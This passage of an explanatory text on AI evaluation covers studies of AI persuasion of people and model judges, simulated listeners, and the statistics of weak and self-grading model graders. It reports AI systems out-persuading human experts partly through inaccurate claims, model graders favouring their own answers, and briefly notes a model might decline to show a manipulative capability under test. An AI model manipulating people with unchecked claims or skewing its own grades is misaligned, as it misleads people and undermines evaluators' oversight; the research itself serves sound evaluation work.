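Experiments on people are slow and expensive, but people are the audience that most evaluators care about. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, each listener rated a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated the stance again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The table shows how much more each group of human persuaders shifted ratings than the control conversations did, and how much further the AI systems shifted them.

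| Human persuaders | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 human debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, were paid to research them and competed for a £1,000 prize. During coaching, 43 of them could practise against the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, listeners could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased giving by 6.6 pence per listener over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

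The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers held it to human message length and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI without these limits wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, it did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of under two either way). The lead therefore depended on the AI being able to send long, fast messages, and a report of it has to include that condition as well as the audience.

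The AI had a statistically significant lead in 45 of 49 subgroups, defined by age, politics and other traits, though the size of the lead varied. It was 8.7 points among people who started fairly opposed to the stance and 3.7 among those who started fairly favourable, who may have had less room to move. So a capability defined by its audience can still produce a stable ranking of persuaders, at least across the kinds of people in the study. All of them had chosen to take part in paid online research, and their persuaders were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who would avoid such conversations may respond differently, and that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom the audience knows and trusts.

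The size of the effect also depends on when it is measured. Among listeners who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero.

The listeners were also poor graders of what they heard. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far listeners' opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had made things up. Their change of opinion measures persuasion directly, but it is a weak measure of the truth or quality of the arguments.

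### Model judges and hard legal questions

Sometimes a language model is the real audience, for example if a court uses one to help decide cases. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested 20 set-ups of judge models on 15 appeal cases that had divided the human judges. Four models, three of which also served as judges, wrote the arguments as advocates, and each advocate appeared at random on either side. If the quality of the advocate made no difference, each would win half the time. Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates as the departure from half:

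$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the judge's persuadability is (75 − 25)/200 = 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges' persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time. With the strongest advocate against the weakest, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, a win rate of 63% to 91%. The same arguments therefore give an advocate a modest advantage before one judge and a large one before another. A judge's persuadability also depends on which advocates it faced.

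A judge with a low persuadability figure may still change its decision easily. GPT-5 nano, a small model, had the lowest average persuadability when set to minimal reasoning. But when Suttle and Lillis showed it only an argument against its initial decision, it switched sides in 82% of trials. When they kept both arguments and reversed their order, its decision changed in 58% of trials, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small model probably chose between the arguments almost at random because it could not tell which was stronger.

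Even how often a single judge is persuaded can depend on what else the conversation contains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, switched in 11% of trials when it saw only the opposing argument and in 55% when the conversation also contained its own earlier decision.

These win rates measure how well an advocate persuades a given judge. If they are used to measure legal quality, the judge becomes a grader again, and its sensitivity to the order of the arguments becomes a source of error. Two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the models did, but neither put GPT-4o last, where the judge models consistently placed it. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, so their rankings are weak evidence of what lawyers in general would think. Even so, the rankings don't support substituting the models' verdicts for lawyers' verdicts.

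### When a model stands in for people

Most automated evaluations of persuasion use a model listener to predict how people would react. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking people for their opinion after every message from a persuader, GPT-5, and comparing their reactions with those of simulated listeners. A language model that simply played the listener scored about 65 out of 100 for human-likeness. Real people scored 80, and a simulation that kept an explicit record of its beliefs and updated them by the rules of probability scored 81. Another model assigned these scores, so their accuracy depends on that grader. The more important findings are that the simple role-playing model responded too readily to a naive persuader, and that the choice of simulated listener changed the ranking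 of leading models.

Simulated listeners can also be too hard to persuade. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), both human persuaders and OpenAI's o3 succeeded more often with people than with a bot designed to be rational. People volunteered more information, but that did not explain the whole difference, so the persuaders must also have used methods that did not work on the bot. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a simulated result is either a lower or an upper bound on the effect on people.

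Some results are more encouraging. *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025), the source of the Reduce Meat evaluation, found that average survey answers from simulated people were close to those of real participants, though mostly somewhat higher. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulated changes of belief did not differ significantly from human ones when the simulations started from realistic opinions, but only for some models.

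However, a simulated listener can match the average human reaction and still be useless for comparing persuaders. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) distinguishes matching the level of a human reaction from matching how it changes when the assistant behaves differently. Suppose a good argument persuades 30% of people and a bad one 10%, while a simulated listener yields to each 20% of the time. Its average across the two arguments is exactly right, but it shows no difference between them.

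Human audiences differ too. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did an exercise in which they played a language model in training had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by AI agents. That would reduce a 50% chance of being persuaded to about 37%. Describing an audience only as "adults" is therefore too vague if some of them have had such training.

A report of a relational capability should identify the listeners, or the model that played them and its instructions. It should also describe what the listeners believed at the start, the task, and the limits on the persuader's messages. Dementaviciute and colleagues add that evaluators should report refusals separately and use several tasks that match the risk they are assessing.

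A result with a weak simulated listener can't be assumed to hold for people without a test. One test is to have several models of clearly different persuasiveness talk to both people and the simulated listener, then check whether the effect sizes and the ranking of the models match. A match would support using the simulation for similar models and topics, but not for much stronger persuaders or other kinds of manipulation. For some kinds of manipulation the test would be unethical, and the evaluator can then only report how the model did against that particular simulated listener. A low score against that listener is poor grounds for releasing a model. The model may be unable to manipulate people, but it may also have declined to try, or the simulated listener may have been immune to something that works on people.

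## What a weak grader's scores can and cannot establish

When a task has right and wrong answers, the true score doesn't depend on who does the grading, and simple algebra relates it to the score a weak grader reports. Dorner and colleagues used this algebra to work out how much a weak grader helps an evaluator who can also get a few true labels, meaning verdicts from an expert or another trusted source. True labels can remove the grader's bias, but the result is still discouraging for anyone who evaluates the best models. If the grader makes at least as many mistakes as the candidate, its verdicts can never replace more than half of the true labels the evaluator would otherwise need, and they usually replace far fewer.

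### Where the bias comes from

Suppose one candidate model has a true score of b. The grader marks this model's correct answers as correct with probability p, which is the grader's true-positive rate. It marks the model's incorrect answers as incorrect with probability q, so its false-positive rate is 1 − q.

In these letters, the earlier formula for the grader score, now called g, becomes:

$$g = b\,p + (1-b)(1-q)$$

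Subtracting the true score gives the bias:

$$g - b = (1-q)(1-b) - (1-p)\,b$$

The first term is the share of all answers that the grader wrongly accepts, and the second is the share it wrongly rejects. In the example of ten mathematics answers, these shares were 10% and 20%, so the bias was −10 points.

The bias in a grader's scores depends on how good the candidate is, even if the grader has the same error rates for every model. A grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 80% of incorrect ones would give a model with a true score of 50% a score of 55%, but a model with a true score of 90% a score of 83%. This happens because the better model produces fewer incorrect answers that could be wrongly accepted and more correct answers that could be wrongly rejected.

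Constant error rates like these still leave the models in the right order. A reversal needs error rates that differ between candidates.

### A complete reversal

Imagine a test of 100 yes-or-no questions with no answer key. The evaluator has a grader model answer the questions and uses its answers as the key. The grader gets 80 right. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets those 80 right and 15 more.

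| Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, grader right | 80 | 80 |
| Model right, grader wrong | 5 | 15 |
| Model wrong, grader wrong | 15 | 5 |
| **True score** | **85** | **95** |
| **Score against the grader's labels** | **95** | **85** |

On the 20 questions that the grader gets wrong, a model can agree with the grader only by being wrong too, so it loses a point for each one it gets right. Model A agrees with the grader on 15 of them and model B on 5, so A finishes ten points ahead even though it is the worse model. A model that never made a mistake would score 80, which is 20 points below a copy of the grader.

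Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs whenever each question has two possible answers and every candidate is right wherever the grader is right. If a is the grader's own accuracy, a candidate's score against the grader's labels is then:

$$g = a + (1 - b)$$

The score falls as b rises, so the ranking comes out exactly backwards.

The assumption is strong because it means no candidate ever misses a question that the grader gets right. Dorner and colleagues base it on an observation by Mania and Sra that when one classifier is better than another on real data, it is mostly better case by case, not just on average. Suppose instead that the candidates' mistakes are independent of the grader's. Model A would then match 68 of the grader's 80 correct labels and 3 of its 20 incorrect ones, for a score of 71. Model B would match 76 and 1, for a score of 77. The scores still rank the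 models correctly, but the gap is six points instead of ten. Real models probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

More answer options shrink the reversal but don't necessarily remove it. With four options, a model that misses a question may choose a different wrong answer from the grader's. If models A and B each pick the grader's wrong answer on a third of the questions that both the model and the grader miss, A scores 85 and B scores about 82.

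Dorner and colleagues looked for the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. In one test, the labels came from GPT-4, which was 84% accurate. The models being ranked included Claude Sonnet and two fictitious models, which the researchers made by correcting enough of Claude's wrong answers to raise its accuracy by 5% and 10%. GPT-4's labels badly distorted the ranking. This result is mainly an illustration, because the researchers built the fictitious models to be right wherever Claude was right.

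The other test is more realistic. Llama-3 70B, which is 79% accurate, supplied the labels used to grade the ten models that led the HELM leaderboard on MMLU in July 2024. The ranking changed a great deal, though it did not fully reverse. Part of the change occurred because Llama-3 70B was one of the ten, and a model graded against its own answers gets full marks.

Another experiment used an artificial grader that gave the right label only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong option at random. It preserved the ranking almost perfectly, even though it was far less accurate than Llama-3 70B, because its random mistakes reduced every candidate's lead by about the same fraction. A real model's mistakes distort the ranking more because only some candidates share them, so the similarity between grader and candidate can matter more than the grader's accuracy.

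In both MMLU tests, the grader answered the questions itself and never saw the candidates' reasoning. A grader that reads an argument can sometimes recognize a correct answer it would not have found. On MT-Bench, a test of how well chatbots follow instructions, model judges compare responses directly and agree with experts about 85% of the time. Even so, Dorner and colleagues note that these judges do not consistently preserve the order of the best models.

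### What a high agreement rate leaves open

Evaluators often defend a grader by citing its agreement rate, which in this notation is:

$$r = b\,p + (1-b)\,q$$

In the yes-or-no example, the grader grades 80% of each model's answers correctly, but its bias is +10 points for model A and −10 points for model B.

The agreement rate does limit how far a grader's score can be from the true score. A grader that is wrong on a share 1 − r of the answers can report a score that is too high or too low by at most 1 − r, which happens when all its mistakes go in the same direction. For example, if a grader with an agreement rate of 85% reports a score of 87%, the true score could be anywhere from 72% to 98%.

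The limit is even looser for comparisons, because the grader may score one model too high and the other too low. Two models are certain to come out in the right order only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 30 points when the agreement rate r is 85%. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so an evaluator would need an agreement rate above 99% for every model to guarantee their order from agreement alone. This is a worst case. Most graders' mistakes will partly cancel out, but an evaluator who knows only the agreement rate can't tell by how much.

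A grader can also have a high agreement rate even if its verdicts contain no information. If a candidate is right 90% of the time, a grader that accepts every answer has an agreement rate of 90%. A grader that accepts a random 90% of the answers has an agreement rate of 82% and no bias. Dorner and colleagues suggest using the average of p and q instead, which they call balanced agreement. Both of these graders score 50% on it.

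### Correcting the scores with a few true labels

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a small labelled sample with predictions for a much larger unlabelled one. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that applies it to AI evaluation, using a model judge's verdicts as the predictions.

If a candidate's true score is 90%, and a grader accepts 90% of correct answers (p = 0.9) and rejects 40% of incorrect ones (q = 0.4), then out of every 100 answers the grader accepts 81 correct ones and 6 incorrect ones. It therefore gives the candidate a score of 87%, a bias of −3 points. Its agreement rate is 85%, because it is right about the 81 correct answers it accepts and the 4 incorrect ones it rejects.

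The evaluator doesn't know any of this at the start. The grader marks 10,000 answers and accepts 87% of them. Experts then mark another 200 answers, chosen at random, and accept 182 of them (91%). The grader accepts 176 of the same 200 (88%). The evaluator now estimates the true score as follows:

1. Take the grader score on the large set, 87%.
2. On the labelled set, subtract the grader's score from the experts' score, which gives 91 − 88 = 3 points.
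3. Add the difference to the grader score, which gives 90%.

With N answers that only the grader has marked and n answers that the experts have marked too, the estimate is:

$$\hat{b} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\right)$$

Here s is the true verdict on an answer and s̃ is the grader's verdict, each either 1 or 0. The second sum estimates the bias and removes it. On average the result equals the true score, whatever kinds of mistakes the grader makes. If the evaluator corrects every model's score this way, the ranking will be right given enough true labels.

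The method needs someone who can supply true labels for a random sample of the candidate's own answers. Getting a random sample is a serious problem for weak-to-strong evaluation because experts may only be able to judge the easier answers. In the earlier example, the grader understated a true score of 90% by 4.5 points on short proofs and by 36 points on long ones. If the experts could only follow the short proofs, their correction would raise the score on long proofs from 54% to just 58.5%.

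Evaluators may also want to use the results so far to decide what to label next, for example by concentrating on two models that are nearly tied. Most versions of the method don't allow for this. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* extends the method to rankings in which earlier preferences affect which pair of models people compare next.

Even with a random sample, the correction adds noise. In the example with 200 expert labels, the corrected estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 2.8 points. Ignoring the grader and averaging the 200 expert verdicts would reduce that to 2.1 points. Using the grader makes the estimate less precise because the grader disagrees with the experts so often that its bias is hard to estimate.

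The remedy is to give the grader less weight. The three steps above amount to adding the difference between the grader's two scores, 87 − 88 = −1 point, to the experts' 91%. The grader scored the labelled sample slightly higher than the large set, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average. The right weight for this difference depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the truth. Here the best weight is about 0.24, so the estimate is 91 − 0.24, or roughly 90.8%. With the best weight, prediction-powered inference is never less precise than the expert labels alone.

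### Why the grader can save at most half of the labels

Dorner and colleagues measure a grader's usefulness by an efficiency factor. If 200 labels and a grader together are as precise as 300 labels alone, the factor is 1.5. When grader verdicts are free and unlimited, the factor is:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true verdicts on one model's answers. It can be calculated from the quantities already defined:

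$$\rho^2 = \frac{b(1-b)(p+q-1)^2}{g(1-g)}$$

In the example, b is 0.9, p + q − 1 is 0.3 and g is 0.87, so ρ² is about 0.07 and the factor is about 1.08. With 10,000 verdicts from a grader that agrees with experts 85% of the time, the evaluator could get the precision of 200 expert labels from 186, about 7% fewer.

The saving is so small because a rejection is only a weak sign that an answer is wrong. Out of 100 answers, the grader rejects 13, and 9 of those are correct.

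Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better with the same labels and verdicts unless it models how the verdicts depend on the individual question. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help much either, because the formula for τ already assumes an unlimited supply.

Their main theorem shows that if the agreement rate is at least 0.5 and no higher than the candidate's true score b, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2. The second condition means the grader makes at least as many mistakes in marking as the candidate does in answering. On yes-or-no questions, where the agreement rate equals the grader's own accuracy, it means the grader is no more accurate than the candidate.

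The proof treats ρ² as a function of the agreement rate, the gap between that rate and b, and q, then checks every place where the maximum could lie. The factor approaches 2 only when the grader never accepts a wrong answer, its agreement rate equals the candidate's true score, and both are close to 100%. Suppose, for example, that the candidate gets 90 answers out of 100 right, and the grader rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 10 correct ones. The grader's agreement rate is then 90% and its efficiency factor is 1.8.

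Half of this grader's rejections are mistakes, which is about the best a grader can do when it makes as many errors as there are to find. Its bias is −10 points, more than three times that of the grader in the earlier example, yet it saves 44% of the labels, while the earlier grader saves 7%. A large bias is not a problem if a small labelled sample can measure it precisely. A grader whose verdicts are only weakly related to correctness is much less useful, even if its score happens to be nearly right.

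The limit is much lower under the assumption that produced the reversed ranking. If questions have two possible answers and the candidate is right on every question the grader gets right, the factor cannot exceed 1.125. For models A and B in the example, the factor is about 1.01, so the grader saves less than 1% of the labels.

### How close real graders come to the limit

Dorner and colleagues calculated the highest possible factor for several real graders. On MMLU, they used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3 70B to grade models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet down to the far weaker Llama-2 7B. The factor was often well below two, and it exceeded two only when leading models graded Llama-2 7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 graded the weaker Llama-3 70B, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

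On MT-Bench, experts and GPT-4 had compared the same pairs of responses from six chatbots. The factor came close to two for some chatbots but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the factor stayed below two even when the strongest model tested graded the weakest.

These figures are upper limits because they assume an unlimited supply of grader verdicts. In the earlier applied studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed, prediction-powered inference rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50% and never doubled it. The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem does not depend on the models' absolute capability, so a newer grader faces the same limit if the candidate has improved as much.

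Halving the number of expert labels can still be worthwhile when each one takes several hours, but an evaluator who would need 1,000 labels without a grader will need at least 500 with one.

### Ways round the limit

The most promising way around this limit is to find tasks on which the grader makes fewer mistakes than the candidate. If the grader makes a fraction ε as many mistakes, it can make each label worth at most 2/ε labels. A grader that makes half as many mistakes could in principle make each label worth four, and one that makes a tenth as many could make it worth twenty. A grader can make fewer mistakes than even the strongest candidate if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or if there is enough data to train a specialized grader.

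Evaluators can also ask the grader for a probability instead of a yes or no. Dorner and colleagues tried this on MMLU, using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each candidate's answer. This raised the factor for every candidate, but it stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It slightly exceeded two for Llama-3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the grader.

A grader that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects, so an evaluator could correct the scores subject by subject. When GPT-4 graded the stronger Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, the factor stayed below two in all 57 MMLU subjects. It exceeded two in 6 subjects when Claude graded GPT-4 and in only 1 when Llama did.

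If only the ranking matters, the evaluator can estimate the gap between two models directly, which cancels some of the errors. This requires different weights for different pairs of models, so the results may contradict one another, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

### Ranking models without any true labels

The factor-two limit applies to methods that assume nothing about how the grader's mistakes are distributed. An evaluator who is willing to assume more can get more out of the same verdicts. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, prove that a weak grader can reveal the true ranking with no true labels at all if two conditions hold:

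- **Constancy:** p and q are the same for every candidate.
- **Monotonicity:** the grader is more likely to accept a correct answer than an incorrect one.

Under these conditions a higher true score always gives a higher grader score, as in the earlier case of shrinking gaps, but the true scores remain unknown. Grader scores of 60% and 70% could come from true scores of 60% and 70% with a perfect grader, or from 50% and 75% with a grader that accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones.

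Vossler and colleagues also allow for graders that treat their own answers differently. If p and q are constant for all the other candidates, two graders and four candidates are enough to identify the ranking.

The reversal example is consistent with this because it breaks both conditions. Its grader accepts 94% of model A's correct answers but only 84% of model B's, and it accepts every incorrect answer from either model.

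The guarantee also fails when there are more than two possible marks for an answer, even if the grader's error rates are constant. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, with 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one. The first two rows below show the grader's marks.

| | Wrong | Partly correct | Correct | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C, if the grader is perfect | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
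| Model D, if the grader is perfect | 40 | 16 | 44 | 104 |
| Model C, if the grader is harsh | 5 | 75 | 20 | 115 |
| Model D, if the grader is harsh | 36 | 20 | 44 | 108 |

If the grader is perfect, model D is better. But the grader might be harsh, marking a fifth of all partly correct answers as wrong. Model C would then have given 75 partly correct answers, 60 of which were marked as such, and model D would have given 20, 16 of which were marked as such, so model C would be better. The harsh grader treats both models the same way and produces the same marks as the perfect grader, so the evaluator could not tell which grader it is by adding more questions. The evaluator needs true labels or some other knowledge of how the grader uses the middle mark.

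Vossler and colleagues tested a method based on these ideas on 19 models, with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini as deliberately weak graders. The method estimates the models' ranking and a range of plausible ranks for each one. The researchers grouped questions by difficulty and analysed each group separately, so that the error rates would be roughly constant within it. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the true ranking, compared with 0.72 for a simple average of the graders' scores. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the simple average did slightly better, at 0.83 against 0.82.

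The method's estimates of its own uncertainty were less reliable. Ranges that should contain a model's true rank 95% of the time did so 85% of the time on GPQA and only 56% of the time on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad mathematics problems with three possible marks. When the researchers allowed for large departures from constancy, the Omni-MATH figure rose to 90%. The Omni-MATH ranks treated as true were also imperfect, because they came from model graders that had seen a reference solution.

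### Testing whether error rates are constant

Constancy would be just as useful to an evaluator who does have some true labels. Solving the formula for g gives the true score directly:

$$b = \frac{g + q - 1}{p + q - 1}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. If p and q are fixed properties of the grader, the evaluator can measure them once, on an old model's answers, and then correct every new model's score without more labels, whereas prediction-powered inference needs fresh labels for each model. But the correction divides by p + q − 1, so when that number is small, it magnifies any error in the estimates of p and q.

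In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this shortcut by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw grader scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
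| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the raw scores put the worse of two real models well ahead, and the margin of error excluded a tie. The same reversal happened with a second grader, Gemma 4 31B. Both graders were larger than the models they graded, so using a larger grader doesn't rule out the problem.

The cause was that the grader's error rates differed between the two models. With Mistral Large grading biology answers, p + q − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, which is close to guessing. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the result much worse. Using separate error rates removed the confident wrong answer but left an uncertainty interval from −64 to +53 points.

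Prediction-powered inference was the only method that identified the right leader in biology, although it made the lead three times too large. Fiedler advises seriously doubting every estimate when a grader is this poor. In mathematics, where the two models were almost tied, the check for constant error rates found no problem, yet correcting both models with shared error rates still gave Qwen a lead that did not exist. Passing that check is therefore not enough to justify sharing error rates when two models are close.

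Even without this problem, the choice between the methods affects how many labels an evaluator needs. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) put the two kinds of correction in one mathematical framework and worked out when prediction-powered inference has the smaller random error.

### Putting bounds on the grader's error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* assumes only that the grader's error rates for the model being tested lie within certain bounds, not that they are the same for every candidate.

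The possible gain is large, because much of the efficiency lost by using a weak grader comes from not knowing its error rates. In the example with 200 expert labels and 10,000 grader verdicts, the efficiency factor was 1.08. If the evaluator knew that p was exactly 0.9 and q exactly 0.4, the paper's formula would give a factor of about 4.6, which would keep rising as the grader marked more answers.

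Nobody knows the error rates exactly, so the method estimates a range for each from the labelled answers. Suppose experts label 100 answers and find 90 correct and 10 incorrect. The grader accepts 81 of the correct answers and rejects 4 of the incorrect ones. The paper's default setting then limits p to between about 85% and 93%, and q to between about 26% and 58%. The range for q is wider because it is estimated from only ten answers. The method, called constrained maximum likelihood, then searches for the combination of b, p and q that best explains all the experts' and the grader's verdicts while keeping p and q within their ranges.

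If the bounds are too narrow and in the wrong place, they can exclude the true error rates, which biases the estimate in a way that collecting more answers does not fix. Bounds may still be useful when labels are scarce, because they also reduce random error. With plenty of labels, random error is small anyway, and a method without bounds eventually does better.

Errors in p are the main danger when the candidate is strong. The paper's analysis implies that if the candidate's true score is 90%, a small error in p shifts the estimate nine times as far as an equal error in q. Evaluators of very capable models therefore most need to know how often the grader rejects correct answers, but the correct answers it rejects may be the ones it is least able to follow.

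In the paper's experiments, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods. A version that sets separate bounds for answers graded with different levels of confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, and helped most when there were few labels. Even if a 30% reduction were added to the full factor of two, each label used with the grader would be worth only about 2.9 labels without the grader.

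The main experiments also paired strong graders with weak candidates. Llama-3.1 8B graded Qwen2.5 0.5B on detecting toxic comments, and Llama-3.3 70B graded the safety of answers by the much older Alpaca 7B. These experiments don't show how much the bounds would help when the candidate is better than its grader.

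## Separating the grader's leniency and favouritism from the model's ability

The corrections described so far need either true labels or assumptions about the grader's error rates. An evaluator who has neither can still have several graders mark the same models' answers. Comparing their scores shows which graders are generous and which favour particular models, but not whether the graders as a group are right.

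### The three parts of a score

Suppose three models each answer the same 100 questions, and each model then grades all three sets of answers, including its own. The table gives the number of answers accepted.

| Model graded | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 | 66 | 76 | **70** |
| B | 46 | 68 | 66 | **60** |
| C | 36 | 46 | 68 | **50** |
| **Mean** | **50** | **60** | **70** | **60** |

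No two graders agree on the order of the models. To find out why, write the score that model i gets from grader j as a sum:

$$s_{ij} = m + a_i + \ell_j + r_{ij}$$

Here m is the grand mean, 60. The model's ability, a, is how far its row mean lies above m, and the grader's leniency, ℓ, is how far its column mean lies above m. "Ability" in this sense is only the graders' average opinion of the model. The residual r is whatever remains, and it represents an interaction between this grader and this model. To calculate it, subtract the row mean and the column mean from the score and add the grand mean, because both of the other means contain it and the subtraction has removed it twice:

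$$r_{ij} = s_{ij} - \bar{s}_{i\cdot} - \bar{s}_{\cdot j} + m$$

For model A graded by itself, this gives 68 − 70 − 50 + 60 = +8. The full set of residuals is:

| Model graded | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8 | −4 | −4 |
| B | −4 | +8 | −4 |
| C | −4 | −4 | +8 |

The models' abilities are +10, 0 and −10, and the graders' leniencies are −10, 0 and +10. When one grader marks two models, its leniency enters both scores and cancels out of the difference, so only the residuals can make the grader's ranking differ from the order of the models' abilities. Model A is 10 points more able than model B, but grader B's residuals add 12 points more to model B's score than to model A's, so grader B scores model B two points higher.

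Leniency cancels only if all the models share the same graders. If each model grades only itself, all three score 68. Models whose average scores are up to 20 points apart look identical, because the weakest model is also the most lenient grader. No statistical method could recover the difference from those three scores.

Residuals have to add up to zero in every row and column, so extra marks in one cell lower the other residuals in its row and column. The negative residuals therefore don't show that the graders mark other models down. If each model gave itself 12 extra points and scored the other two without bias, the residuals would be exactly those in the table.

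### Eleven models that graded one another

Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, did this calculation on a much larger scale. Their benchmark has 300 questions about pictures, and they varied how much of the picture and the question a model saw at a time. Eleven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters produced 158,400 conversations. Each model then graded every conversation against a reference answer, for a total of about 1.74 million verdicts.

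The models' average scores ranged from 0.334 to 0.629, and the graders' average marks ranged from 0.404 to 0.720. Teja and colleagues conclude that the choice of grader affects a score about as much as the choice of model. This is a good reason not to compare scores from studies that used different graders, even when the graders were given the correct answer. Rankings by a single grader are less affected, since its leniency cancels out.

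The residuals are more worrying for rankings. All eleven models had a positive residual when they graded themselves, which has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening if the signs were random. These residuals averaged 2.6 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 for Ministral-3-8B to 12.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model in the study. Self-grading would therefore have made the weakest model look much closer to the others.

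Teja and colleagues instead scored the open models by majority vote among the eleven graders. In a sample of 400 conversations, the vote matched human verdicts 96.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the best single grader. The graders were unanimous on only 27.8% of the sample, where the vote matched human verdicts 99.1% of the time. When they were split, it matched 94.8% of the time.

### Positive residuals without favouritism

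A model can have a positive residual for itself without favouring itself. A grader that makes more mistakes compresses the gaps between models, as the formula for constant error rates showed. Suppose three models with true scores of 80%, 60% and 40% grade themselves and one another, and the better models are better graders. The strongest makes no grading mistakes. The middle one accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, and the weakest accepts 80% and 40%. Each grader has the same error rates for every model, including itself.

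| Model graded | Strong grader | Middle grader | Weak grader | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 76 | 72 | **76** |
| Middle | 60 | 62 | 64 | **62** |
| Weak | 40 | 48 | 56 | **48** |
| **Mean** | **60** | **62** | **64** | **62** |

The self-grading residuals are +6, 0 and +6. The weak grader seems to favour itself because it can't tell good answers from bad ones, which pulls every score towards the middle. The strong grader seems to favour itself because it is the only one that gives the best model full credit. All three graders still rank the models correctly, so a residual changes a ranking only if it is large enough and of the right kind.

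This explanation could account for some of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's 12.9 points if the model was a poor grader as well as a poor candidate. But it doesn't predict positive residuals for models in the middle of the range, so it probably doesn't account for all eleven.

The two explanations can be compared using the scores in *CyclicJudge*. Five models graded themselves and one another on MindEval, a test in which a model supports a simulated mental health patient and receives marks from 1 to 5. Two of them appear to favour themselves strongly. After the means for each grader and each graded model are subtracted, the residual is +0.80 marks for Claude Sonnet 4.6 grading itself and +0.65 for Qwen 2.5 7B grading itself.

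Qwen used a narrow range of marks. Its average marks for the five models ran from 3.26 to 4.04, while Claude's ran from 1.74 to 4.84. One way to allow for this is to plot the marks a grader gave the other four models against the average marks those models got from the other graders, and fit a straight line. The line then predicts what the grader would give itself if it marked itself the same way it marked the others. The prediction is about 3.7 for both Qwen and Claude. Qwen gave itself 3.26, which shows narrow marking and no favouritism, but Claude gave itself 4.84. A line through four points is a rough guide, but the difference between the two cases is large. The panel as a whole also rated Claude the best model, so Claude's high mark for itself was partly justified.

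### Leniency changes with the test

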